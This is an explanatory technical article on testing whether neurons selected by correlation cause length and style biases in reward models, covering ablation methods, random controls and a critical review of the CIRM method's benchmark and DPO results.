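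The large effects in the first two layers are also less informative than they look. Early blocks process the individual words, so replacing their output at every position changes the input to all the later layers. That would affect almost any score, even if those blocks do nothing specific to helpfulness.

The study provides limited evidence about neurons because it tests whole blocks and uses only one pair of responses for each quality. Nadaf also warns that the individual correlations are only point estimates. Still, the study shows that adding up direct contributions cannot replace an intervention.

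This is especially true of CIRM's length neurons, most of which are in the query projections. A query coordinate affects the reward only by changing how much the attention block takes from each position, so its direct contribution to the running sum is zero no matter how much the reward depends on it.

The size of a neuron's activation is no better a guide to its effect. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) examines 256 filters (the counterpart of neurons in a convolutional network) in a text sentiment classifier. Across 100 inputs, the correlation between a filter's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.19.

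### When all the correlations agree on the wrong answer

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows that a mistaken explanation can look convincing. The paper audits DiffHeads, a method for finding the attention heads responsible for social bias in chat models. DiffHeads prompts a model to choose between two social groups, for example by naming the more trustworthy one, and labels the response unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines. It scores each head based on the head's output during the response, then selects the heads that score highly on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

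Alam suspected that the scores reflected length, because picking a group takes fewer words than declining. To check, Alam ranked the heads again by comparing long responses with short ones, ignoring the fairness labels. The two sets of results had a correlation of −0.950 across all the heads in Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.768 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, nine of the ten heads most associated with unfair responses were also among the ten most associated with short ones. Further checks also supported the length explanation, including one that scored only the first 12 tokens of every response.

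Alam then asked the same 60 questions with four different prompts, including one that requested a detailed explanation and one that requested a single short sentence. This produced long unfair responses and short fair ones, which had been rare in the original data. Over all the responses together, the selected heads' score still had a strong correlation with length, at −0.758. Within each prompt, the pattern broke down:

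| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Responses to the short-sentence prompt averaged 10.1 tokens, with a standard deviation of 5.6, and length explained 1% of the variance in the score. Alam calls this result decisive, but we would expect a weak correlation over such a narrow range of lengths even if the heads did respond to length.

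The comparison between prompts is more convincing. After adjustment for other factors, the score was high for the short sentences (about 10 tokens on average) and the step-by-step answers (about 384), but low for the detailed explanations (about 165). A signal that rises or falls steadily with length can't produce that order. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance, although the prompts differed in wording and format as well as in the length they requested.

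Ruling out length didn't prove that the heads carried bias. Among the short-sentence responses, the unfair label almost perfectly matched whether the response named one of the groups, so the score could reflect unfairness or the mention of a group. Setting the selected heads' outputs to zero also didn't make the models fairer. The one apparent improvement came from a version of Llama in which 31% of the responses no longer fitted either label. Such damage would be harder to notice in a reward model because it always returns a number.

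Alam predicted that the heads would follow length, and reports that the predictions about the fairness label failed. The extra correlations didn't reveal the error because they came from data in which length, label and prompt varied together. A neuron search can go wrong in the same way if it selects a neuron that has a high rho with length across RewardBench but doesn't respond when the answer to a given prompt gets longer.

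### Selected neurons that did matter

There is also good evidence that neurons found by correlation can affect a model's behavior. The most relevant example is the language neurons of Kojima and colleagues, because CIRM uses the same selection rule. Setting those neurons to values typical of a target language was sufficient to change the language a model wrote in. The experiment didn't show that the neurons were necessary, because it didn't remove them. For a reward model that overrates long answers, we need evidence that the bias shrinks when length can no longer change the neurons' activations.

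Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from translation networks by setting the neurons to zero. They trained several networks on the same task and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, reasoning that independently trained networks would all learn the most important signals. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points.

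That ranking didn't use labels, so it differs from a search for length neurons. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by how useful they were for predicting parts of speech or word meanings. Removing the top neurons in these rankings did less damage than removing the top neurons in the ranking without labels, but more than removing the least important ones. Correlation with a label therefore gave some information about which neurons the network needed.

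Some neurons that tracked a word's position ranked near the top of both kinds of list. This makes it more plausible that a network would use a neuron that tracks length, but position is useful for translation because word order matters. It's less clear why a reward model would need to track the length of an answer, unless the people who compared the training responses tended to prefer longer ones.

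Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, that a single direction in a model's activations, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Changing this direction affected the model's output on both artificial tasks and SST. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a similar direction from three language models made it harder to read sentiment from them, while removing random directions of matched size did not. The paper doesn't claim that the direction is the only cause of the models' sentiment judgements. These results are compatible with Donnelly and Roegiest's, because removing a direction can affect a signal in many neurons at once, including the copies that remain when only one neuron is removed.

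## Testing the candidates by intervention

To find out whether a candidate neuron affects the reward, we have to change its activation while keeping the response fixed. If the score changes, the neuron caused the change. The result depends on the replacement value we choose, and it means little without results from the same test on other neurons.

### Choosing the replacement value

To overwrite a neuron, we interrupt the network just after it computes the vector containing the neuron, replace that coordinate, and run the later layers on the modified vector. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) calls this a hard intervention, meaning a constant replaces the calculation that normally produces the activation, while every other calculation stays the same.

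| Method | New activation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Zero means that the signal is absent |
| Mean or median | The neuron's average or middle value over many responses | A typical value is neutral |
| Resampling | Its value on some other response | Values from two responses can be mixed without damage |
| Patching | Its value on the other member of a controlled pair | The two members differ only in the attribute |

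If a neuron's activation rises from 2.0 for short answers to 3.0 for long ones, zeroing the neuron removes that difference but also lowers the activation by at least 2.0 in every response. Fixing the activation at its median of 2.5 removes the same difference and shifts it by at most 0.5.

A neuron's mean and median activation can differ a lot if it tracks a rare attribute. If its activation is 1 for the 10% of responses with bold text and 0 for the rest, its mean is 0.1, a value it never takes, and its median is 0, the same as for a response without bold text. For a neuron that tracks length, the median roughly corresponds to a response of medium length. But we compute each neuron's median separately, so thousands of medians may form a combination that no real response produces.

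Resampling avoids that problem if all the candidates take their values from the same donor response. The result then depends on the donor, so we need to average over many donors.

Patching is the most direct test for length. We run the model on the short version of an answer, store the candidates' activations, and run it on the long version with the stored values in place. We can also patch in the opposite direction. If L is the long version, S is the short one and m stands for the candidates' activations, the two effects are

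removed from the long version = r(L, m(L)) − r(L, m(S))

added to the short version = r(S, m(L)) − r(S, m(S)),

where r(L, m(S)) is the score of the long version with the candidates at the short version's values. The results can be very different. In the toy model in which the reward depends on the larger of two copies, n2 and n3, patching only n2 removes nothing from the score of the 500-word response. But it adds 1.2 points to the score of the 100-word response, which is the whole gap between them. Anyone who patched only into short responses would conclude that n2 carries the entire bias.

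### Activations the model never produces

Zeroing can make neurons look important when they carry no information about the question being tested. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 feed-forward neurons by the measured or estimated effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's lead for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for ten new questions, where the lead fell by 24%.

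Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, or with the average of those values, and the lead barely changed. The neurons' activations were typically about 2.5 and usually stayed within about 0.1 of their average, whatever the question. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and zeroing them removed it. Nothing in the experiment suggested that they held information about Paris or any other capital.

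A search for length neurons could run into the same problem, because Spearman correlation ignores the size of a change. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 2.50 to 2.56 as answers get longer. Its rho could be 1, but zeroing it would change the activation about 40 times as much as that rise. If zeroing reduces a length bias but replacing the activation with its median, resampling it and patching it do not, the most likely explanation is that zeroing has damaged the score in general.

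Researchers disagree on which replacement to use. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared zeroing with mean ablation and chose zeroing because the effects of mean ablation varied much more between models. This is a weak reason, because Yavuz's zeroing results were also very consistent but misleading. The greater variation under mean ablation may reflect real differences in what the neurons do in each model.

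### The last token or every token

CIRM selects neurons by their activations at the last token, but the description of the method doesn't specify the token positions at which it then fixes them. This choice affects what we can conclude from an intervention.

Fixing a neuron's activation at the last token affects only the calculations at that position. If the same neuron also activates at each double asterisk earlier in the response, attention can still carry the effects of those activations to the last token. A last-token intervention does even less for candidates in the key and value projections. No earlier position can attend to the last token, so its key and value matter only when it attends to itself.

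Fixing a neuron at every position blocks these earlier routes, but the medians from the last token may be far from the neuron's normal activations elsewhere, because the last token is usually a formatting marker. If a neuron's activation is about 2 at the marker and about 0 at ordinary words, fixing it at 2 throughout a 500-token response would create 499 unusual activations. We should therefore compute separate medians for ordinary tokens.

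Patching at every position also requires the two responses to line up token by token, which a long and a short version cannot do. It works for edits such as replacing exclamation marks with full stops, which usually leaves the number of tokens unchanged. For length, it's simplest to patch at the last token, then run a second test that replaces the neurons' activations with their medians at all positions. If only the second test reduces the bias, the signal probably reaches the reward head from the neurons' activations at earlier tokens.

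### CIRM's causal reading

Shinoda and colleagues justify the median edit with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a mediator from the part that doesn't. They credit the idea to Jesse Vig and colleagues, who used this framework in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. In CIRM, the response x is the treatment (the thing that varies), the candidates' activations m(x) are the mediator, and the reward r is the outcome.

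Shinoda and colleagues write the reward as r(x, m(x)), as if the candidates' activations were a second input that we could set separately. For two responses x1 and x2 to the same prompt, they define

total effect = r(x1, m(x1)) − r(x2, m(x2))

controlled direct effect = r(x1, m*) − r(x2, m*).

The total effect is the ordinary difference in score between the two responses, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability. The controlled direct effect is the difference in score when the candidate neurons are fixed at the same values m* for both responses. CIRM uses the medians as m* and prefers whichever response scores higher with the neurons fixed at those values.

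They also tried setting m* to zero, and tried giving x1 the activations of x2, which estimates what they call the natural direct effect:

r(x1, m(x2)) − r(x2, m(x2)).

They report that medians worked best on reward model benchmarks, but give no figures for the alternatives. Because the medians are fixed, each response also gets its own score, and we can rank any number of answers. The natural direct effect requires a pair of responses, and it can depend on which one we call x1, because that decides whose activations both responses get.

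Benchmark accuracy is a sensible way to choose an edit that people will use, but we can't tell from it which replacement best reveals what information the neurons carry.

### What the formula removes

The controlled direct effect leaves out everything that passes through the chosen neurons. To see this, suppose that the candidates' contribution g(m(x)) simply adds to the contribution c(x) of the rest of the network:

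r(x, m(x)) = c(x) + g(m(x)).

Then

total effect − controlled direct effect = g(m(x1)) − g(m(x2)).

The edit removes the candidates' whole contribution to the difference in score, whether it comes from length, errors, useful detail or a mixture of them, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Take a short, correct response x1 and a long, incorrect response x2:

| | c | g | Original score | Score without g |
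|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct (x1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Long and incorrect (x2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The total effect is 0.5 in favor of the correct answer. The controlled direct effect is −0.3, so the edited model scores the incorrect one higher. (Fixing g at a constant other than zero would add the same amount to both scores.) The formula gives −0.3 whether g penalises errors or length. In the first case, the edit has removed something the model needs; in the second, it has removed a bias against long answers, although it still led to the wrong choice here.

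We can compute a controlled direct effect for any set of neurons, even a random one, so computing it is not evidence that the neurons carried a bias. The result isolates the effect of content only if length affects the reward solely through the candidate neurons and nothing else affects the reward through them, and the calculation doesn't test either condition.

Controlled pairs help because both responses have the same content. If holding the candidate neurons fixed shrinks the score difference within these pairs, the neurons probably carried some of the effect of length, or of whatever else the rewriting changed. We can't draw that conclusion from natural pairs, because their responses may also differ in content.

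### A test protocol

For each controlled pair, the reward gap is the score of the longer version minus the score of the shorter one. We average the gaps over all pairs, fix the candidates, and average again. Then

share removed = 1 − (average gap after) / (average gap before).

Averaging the gaps before dividing is important because a few pairs with small original gaps would otherwise dominate the result. For example, a pair whose gap goes from 0.01 to −0.09 has a share removed of 1,000%. A share above 100% means the edited model now prefers shorter answers.

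A reasonable test has six steps:

1. Make controlled pairs from prompts that played no part in computing the correlations, the medians or k. Measure the average gap, and resample the prompts to get a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, there may be no length bias to explain.
2. Fix the candidates at their medians and compute the share removed. Repeat the test by patching in both directions.
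3. Do the same with at least ten matched random sets, each with the same number of neurons per layer and module as the candidates.
4. Fix the neurons selected for another attribute, such as overlap with the prompt, leaving out any that are also on the length list.
5. Measure accuracy and the average gap on unrelated pairs, for example a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length.
6. Repeat these measurements for several values of k and plot a dose curve, which shows the share removed as the number of fixed neurons grows.

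Ten random sets are enough to show roughly how much the results vary, but too few to give strong statistical evidence. The p-value formula from the permutation test applies here, with random sets in place of shuffles. With ten sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets.

Matching the layers can make a large difference to the comparison. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the neurons with the highest average activations in reward models trained for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%. Random sets with the same proportion of neurons in each layer as the real sets overlapped by 30%. If each set contains 10% of the neurons, sets drawn uniformly from the whole network should overlap by only about 5%, so comparing against them would have made the observed overlap look far more surprising than it was.

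We should also match the size of the intervention between the candidates and the random neurons. A neuron that never varies doesn't change when we fix it at its median, so a random set with many such neurons would make the candidates look better than they are. One solution is to draw random neurons with standard deviations similar to those of the candidates. If we zero the neurons instead, their average distance from zero matters more.

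Even a matched random set may contain neurons that carry information about length, since a large share of the network may correlate with it. A second group of random sets, drawn only from neurons whose rho with length is near zero, can help distinguish this from general damage to the model. If the unrestricted sets reduce the length gap and the low-correlation sets don't, information about length is probably widespread in the network. If both reduce it, general damage is the more likely explanation.

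The protocol takes much less compute than training a reward model. With 500 controlled pairs, seven values of k, and 21 sets for each k (the candidates, one set for another attribute and 19 random sets), the median edits require 147,000 runs of the model. 32-bit precision is worth using because rounding could hide small changes. Yavuz repeated the capitals experiment this way because bfloat16 was too coarse for the effects of single neurons.

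### A worked example

Suppose the longer version of an answer scores 1.20 points higher on average, and holding the candidate neurons fixed lowers this gap to 0.90. The intervention removes 1 − 0.90/1.20 = 25% of the gap. For a pair with the average gap, the Bradley-Terry probability that the longer version wins falls only from 77% to 71%.

If ten matched random sets leave gaps between 0.85 and 1.20, this result shows very little. The random sets remove between 0% and 29% of the gap, so at least one of them removes more than the candidates do, and the p-value is at least 2/11, or 0.18.

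The following invented results would be much more convincing:

| Neurons fixed | Length gap | Correctness gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Length candidates | 0.90 | 1.95 |
| Ten matched random sets | 1.14 to 1.22 | 1.90 to 2.03 |
| Candidates for overlap | 1.17 | 1.85 |

Intervening on the candidate neurons reduces the length bias far more than intervening on any random set, while intervening on the neurons for overlap hardly changes it. The model also still distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones after the candidates are changed. However, three-quarters of the length bias remains, so other neurons must produce most of it or be able to compensate for the change.

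Suppose the correctness gap had also shrunk by 25%, from 2.00 to 1.50. If the edit shrinks every difference in score by the same proportion, the responses stay in the same order and best-of-N sampling returns the same answers, even though the length gap has shrunk by 25%.

Accuracy alone wouldn't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores, so the protocol also measures the average gap on unrelated pairs.

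The dose curve would add evidence if the share removed grew with k for the candidates but stayed near zero for the random sets. If it grew just as quickly for the random sets, the effect would depend more on how many neurons we fixed than on which ones.

### How published studies have used controls

Shinoda and colleagues compare CIRM with the unmodified reward models and with two corrections that adjust the score for length. None of these baselines edits a random set of neurons, so the benchmark results can show whether the edit is useful, but not whether its usefulness depends on which neurons were selected.

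Tanwar and Atanasova compared the effect of zeroing selected neurons in reward models with that of zeroing random ones. They trained 54 reward models from six language models, for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, with three random seeds for each combination. In each reward model, they selected the top 10% of feed-forward neurons by average activation on the relevant training data. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 percentage points in the harmlessness models, and accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points in the helpfulness models. Zeroing random neurons had a smaller effect.

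This is good evidence that the selected neurons affect the score, but it's less clear that they are specific to one goal. In the harmlessness models, accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points on the six harmlessness tasks where it had been about 70% or higher. It rose by 25 and 27 points on the other two, where it had been below 12%. In those two tasks, the correct choice is the response that answers a harmless request rather than the one that refuses it. Zeroing the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models had a similar effect on the same eight tasks. Accuracy rose on the six where it had been below 20% and fell on the two where it had been above 90%.

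Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each group of neurons supports its own goal and often suppresses the other. But weakening the score would also move accuracies towards chance, lowering high ones and raising very low ones. They found that scores became more concentrated around zero after they zeroed the neurons, which fits this simpler explanation.

The random baseline is inconclusive because the random neurons were drawn uniformly, without matching the layers of the selected neurons. The selected neurons were also chosen for high average activation, so zeroing them tends to cause a bigger change than zeroing random ones. Random sets matched by layer, with similar average activations, would have been a fairer test.

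Xu and colleagues used a wider range of control sets for their "value neurons", which predict correct answers. They zeroed 1% of the neurons in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. These are the averages over four layers:

| Neurons zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that predict the next token | 76.4% |
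| Neurons with the largest output weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons ranked highest by Wanda | 65.8% |

Wanda is a pruning method that estimates which parts of a network we can remove with little damage. The next-token neurons are the most useful control for a length search, because Xu and colleagues selected them with the same procedure but for a different target. The small effect of these neurons suggests that the procedure doesn't simply find neurons that any intervention would damage. In a length search, neurons selected for another attribute can serve as this control.

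In one of these layers, Xu and colleagues also tested four sets of coordinates associated with unusually large activations or weights, or with tokens that attract a lot of attention. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on MATH500 by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

They then checked whether the damage was limited to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in that layer lowered accuracy by 38.2, 40.2 and 16.0 points on three reasoning benchmarks, but changed it by only +3.6 and −3.0 points on two tests of factual recall. This check corresponds to measuring a reward model's accuracy on unrelated pairs. However, reasoning answers are usually much longer than factual ones, so accuracy might have fallen more on reasoning because a small disturbance at each token had more chances to cause an error. Testing factual questions with long answers would help separate these explanations.

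Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary, and they only zeroed the neurons. Yavuz's capital-city experiment suggests that they should repeat the test with mean or resampled values before concluding that the neurons carry information about success.

### More than one set can work

A set of neurons may pass every control even if other sets could pass too. Yavuz tested this after Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, published an experiment on a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with those neurons removed and 0.91 with 18 random neurons from the same layers removed. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires.

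The experiment used three smaller language models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from the first step alone (who the main character is). In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, here "Simba", above the correct one. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

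Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's original lead for the correct answer was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13). However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the results.

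These experiments are small, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and one random set per question, but they suggest two changes to a test of length neurons. We should measure the average reward gap instead of counting how often the preferred response changes, because many different sets of neurons can reverse a near tie. After the candidates pass, we should also repeat the test with the next 2k neurons in the ranking. If those remove as much of the gap, the original list isn't a complete or unique set of length neurons.

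Testing every subset is impossible with thousands of candidates, but testing random subsets can show whether a few neurons cause most of the effect. The effects of single neurons also overlapped. In Yavuz's two-step questions, a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

Yavuz also patched in activations from a different two-step question. Those activations couldn't supply the relevant intermediate answer, but they still reduced the model's lead by roughly 85% to 92% in the median case. Much of the original effect could therefore have come from disrupting the correct answer rather than supplying "Simba".

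For the corresponding check on length, we take the candidates' activations from an unrelated response of the same length and patch them into the long response. If the neurons encode only length, the score should hardly change. If it falls about as much as it does when we patch from the short version, then probably either the candidates also encode something else or mixing activations from two responses is enough to disturb the score.

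## What the published results show

Shinoda and colleagues tested whether CIRM's edit helped reward models choose the better response on two benchmarks. They then used the edited models to label training data, and evaluated the language models they trained on those labels. They report no controlled-pair test or random-neuron control. They also report no confidence intervals, so the counts and sampling errors below are calculated from their published figures.

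The edited reward models were GRM and the larger FsfairX. They were compared with their unedited versions, two methods that correct scores for length, and INF, an unedited reward model with 70 billion parameters.

### Two corrections for length

The simpler method is the length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character, so an answer 1,000 characters longer than another loses one extra point. If the two answers had equal scores before the penalty, the Bradley-Terry probability that the longer one wins falls from 50% to 27%. The right size for the penalty depends on how widely a model's scores are spread. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that a penalty of 0.001 made no difference to one reward model whose scores ranged over hundreds of points.

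Huang and colleagues proposed locally weighted regression, which estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. It assumes that each reward is the sum of a quality score and a term that depends only on length. To estimate that term for one response:

1. Take the responses closest to it in length, giving the closest ones the most weight.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts reward from length, and find its value at this response's length.
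3. Repeat the fit with less weight on responses whose rewards are far from the line.
4. Subtract the final value from the response's reward.

Suppose answers of about 1,500 characters have an average reward of 2.0, and answers of about 300 characters have an average of 0.5. Subtracting these averages lowers a long answer's score from 2.2 to 0.2 and a short answer's from 1.0 to 0.5, so the short answer now scores higher.

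Subtracting the estimated effect of length works if long and short answers are equally good on average. They aren't in RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter response scores 60%. Across 33 reward models, the regression raised the RewardBench score by an average of 2.93 points, compared with 2.18 for the length penalty. Some of that gain probably comes from the fact that the benchmark favours short answers. Huang and colleagues got the best average result by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated effect of length.

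### RewardBench in pairs

If an edit reduces length bias, it should help most on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. The percentages in Shinoda and colleagues' paper fit 1,210 such pairs, and 885 where people preferred the longer response. These are the resulting numbers of correct choices, with the change from the unedited model in brackets:

| Reward model | Longer response preferred (885) | Shorter response preferred (1,210) |
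|---|---|---|
| GRM | 796 | 1,081 |
| GRM, length penalty | 780 (−16) | 1,101 (+20) |
| GRM, regression | 802 (+6) | 1,069 (−12) |
| GRM, CIRM | 798 (+2) | 1,082 (+1) |
| FsfairX | 842 | 943 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 827 (−15) | 1,030 (+87) |
| FsfairX, regression | 827 (−15) | 1,040 (+97) |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 843 (+1) | 944 (+1) |

CIRM improved accuracy in both groups, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, whereas the other methods usually gained in one and lost in the other. But CIRM gained only one or two pairs in each group, and an edit that did almost nothing would also avoid a trade-off. These are net changes, so CIRM may have reversed more choices than the table suggests, with new errors offsetting corrections.

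FsfairX is the more informative case because it has a clear length bias. Its accuracy is 95.1% when the longer response is better and 77.9% when the shorter one is, a gap of 17.2 points. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but Huang and colleagues also found that FsfairX chose correctly in only 7 of 17 pairs from a test designed to expose length bias. The length penalty cut the accuracy gap to 8.3 points and the regression cut it to 7.5, while CIRM left it at 17.2.

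GRM's initial gap was only 0.6 points, so there was little length bias to remove on this benchmark. The regression made GRM slightly worse at recognising good short answers. A likely reason is that GRM was correctly giving shorter responses higher scores on average, and the regression removed that advantage.

CIRM also had small effects on the other four attributes, with a net change of at most three pairs in any group. In pairs where the preferred response had fewer paragraphs, GRM made three fewer correct choices and FsfairX two fewer. Shinoda and colleagues had expected an improvement on these pairs, and suggest that the edits for different biases may interact. Neither model's results for bold text changed.

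The overall RewardBench score rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM, the same score as with the length penalty. For FsfairX it rose from 86.68% to 86.80%, compared with 89.67% for the penalty and 90.08% for the regression.

### RM-Bench and elaborate style

RM-Bench is a second public benchmark that tests whether style interferes with how a reward model scores content. In its Easy split the better response has the more elaborate style, in the Hard split the worse response does, and in the Normal split both have the same style. A model that gives too much weight to elaborate style will do much better on Easy than on Hard.

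| Accuracy | GRM Easy | GRM Hard | GRM gap | FsfairX Easy | FsfairX Hard | FsfairX gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.68% | 45.68% | 41.0 | 88.43% | 49.82% | 38.6 |
| Length penalty | 84.00% | 51.25% | 32.8 | 82.39% | 59.55% | 22.8 |
| Regression | 69.52% | 66.96% | 2.6 | 59.64% | 80.07% | −20.4 |
| CIRM | 86.18% | 47.59% | 38.6 | 88.95% | 49.04% | 39.9 |

CIRM narrowed GRM's gap by 2.4 points, or about 6%. This is the clearest benchmark evidence that the edit reduces a bias, particularly because GRM's accuracy on the Normal split also rose slightly, from 71.47% to 71.87%. However, FsfairX's gap widened by 1.3 points.

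The regression overcorrected FsfairX, which became much better at choosing plain responses than elaborate ones. Its overall accuracy, the average of the three splits, hardly changed, going from 71.33% to 71.28%, because the losses on Easy offset the gains on Hard. The length penalty gave the highest overall accuracy for both models.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that CIRM helped FsfairX less than GRM because it edited fewer neurons, about 1,900 compared with 21,500 in GRM. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by editing more neurons in FsfairX. Their tuning procedure could have selected ten times as many length neurons for FsfairX but didn't, perhaps because a larger edit would have lowered accuracy. The neurons most correlated with length in FsfairX may also contribute little to its bias, or other neurons may carry the same signal. Measuring how FsfairX's bias changes as more neurons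 are edited would help to separate these explanations.

### Labelling answers for DPO

The next test was whether CIRM produces better training data for DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as an alternative to reinforcement learning. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) begins with the model that would be optimal under the usual RLHF objective. If π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, the optimal model writes it with probability

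π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another in the Bradley-Terry formula. We can therefore train the language model π directly on a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l by minimising

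−log sigmoid(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))).

This raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The reward model is used only to decide which answer is chosen and which is rejected.

Shinoda and colleagues trained two language models this way, Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (nine billion). They used answers that the two models had generated for the experiments in *SimPO* (2024), which presents a variant of DPO. Pairing the best and worst answers to each prompt gave about 60,000 training pairs.

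The table shows how often the chosen answer had more of each attribute than the rejected one, among pairs that differed in it:

| Attribute | GRM | GRM, CIRM | FsfairX | FsfairX, CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 54.85% | 51.71% | 63.19% | 63.35% |
| Paragraphs | 55.88% | 52.14% | 57.44% | 57.75% |
| Overlap | 55.51% | 55.99% | 54.56% | 54.24% |
| Exclamation marks | 67.61% | 61.90% | 51.95% | 53.02% |
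| Bold text | 65.25% | 64.97% | 67.13% | 68.27% |

With 60,000 pairs, the standard error of each length share is about 0.2 points, so the 3.1-point fall in GRM's share is very unlikely to be chance. The longer answer won in about 1,900 fewer pairs. GRM's labels also favored paragraphs and exclamation marks less. Shinoda and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent, but the share for overlap rose slightly.

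CIRM didn't reduce length bias in FsfairX's labels, and four of the five shares rose a little. The length penalty lowered FsfairX's length share to 41.11%, and the regression lowered it to 41.66%. The penalty lowered GRM's length share to 25.65%, so the shorter answer won almost three times in four. We don't know the right share, since longer answers are sometimes better, but a share this low probably means the penalty overcorrected.

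### How the trained language models performed

Shinoda and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the win rate is how often it judges the tested model's answer better. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a model can raise its win rate just by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a win rate that corrects for length. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, and the corrected rate is the average prediction when the length difference is set to zero.

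| Labels from | Llama 3, length-controlled | Llama 3, raw | Gemma 2, length-controlled | Gemma 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 26.09% | 32.06% | 48.37% | 40.19% |
| GRM | 37.53% | 47.47% | 58.77% | 57.24% |
| GRM, length penalty | 44.49% | 40.18% | 61.52% | 50.04% |
| GRM, regression | 39.77% | 47.59% | 59.92% | 55.55% |
| GRM, CIRM | 41.89% | 50.13% | 59.19% | 56.62% |
| FsfairX | 37.78% | 49.74% | 55.32% | 58.56% |
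| FsfairX, length penalty | 44.03% | 46.88% | 60.96% | 54.56% |
| FsfairX, regression | 43.11% | 47.07% | 60.60% | 51.32% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 39.49% | 51.19% | 57.76% | 60.52% |
| INF | 40.63% | 49.61% | 58.98% | 61.51% |

CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of language model and reward model, by 4.36, 1.71, 0.42 and 2.44 points. The length penalty raised it more than CIRM did in all four combinations, and the regression raised it more in three. But CIRM had a higher raw win rate than both length corrections in all four combinations.

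The raw win rate is the less reliable measure because the judge may favor long answers. With GRM's labels, Llama 3's answers averaged 2,201 characters under CIRM and 1,571 under the length penalty. The penalty's low raw win rate could therefore reflect the loss of useful detail, the judge's length bias, or both. Shinoda and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and point out that the length corrections also tended to lower scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10. CIRM raised two MT-Bench scores and lowered two, each by at most 0.12.

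CIRM's weakest result came from combining Gemma 2 with GRM. The length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.42 points, the raw win rate fell by 0.62, and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.89. These results conflict with Shinoda and colleagues' claim that CIRM consistently improved alignment without trade-offs.

### How large is the sampling error?

If we treat each AlpacaEval judgement as a win or a loss, a win rate of 40% on 805 prompts has a standard error of

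√(0.4 × 0.6 / 805) = 1.7 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two models would be 2.4 points if their results were independent, giving a 95% interval of about ±4.8 points. Their results are probably correlated because the models answer the same prompts, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink the interval to ±3.4 points. The true error may be smaller still, because the judge's preferences can be partial and the length-controlled rate comes from a regression.

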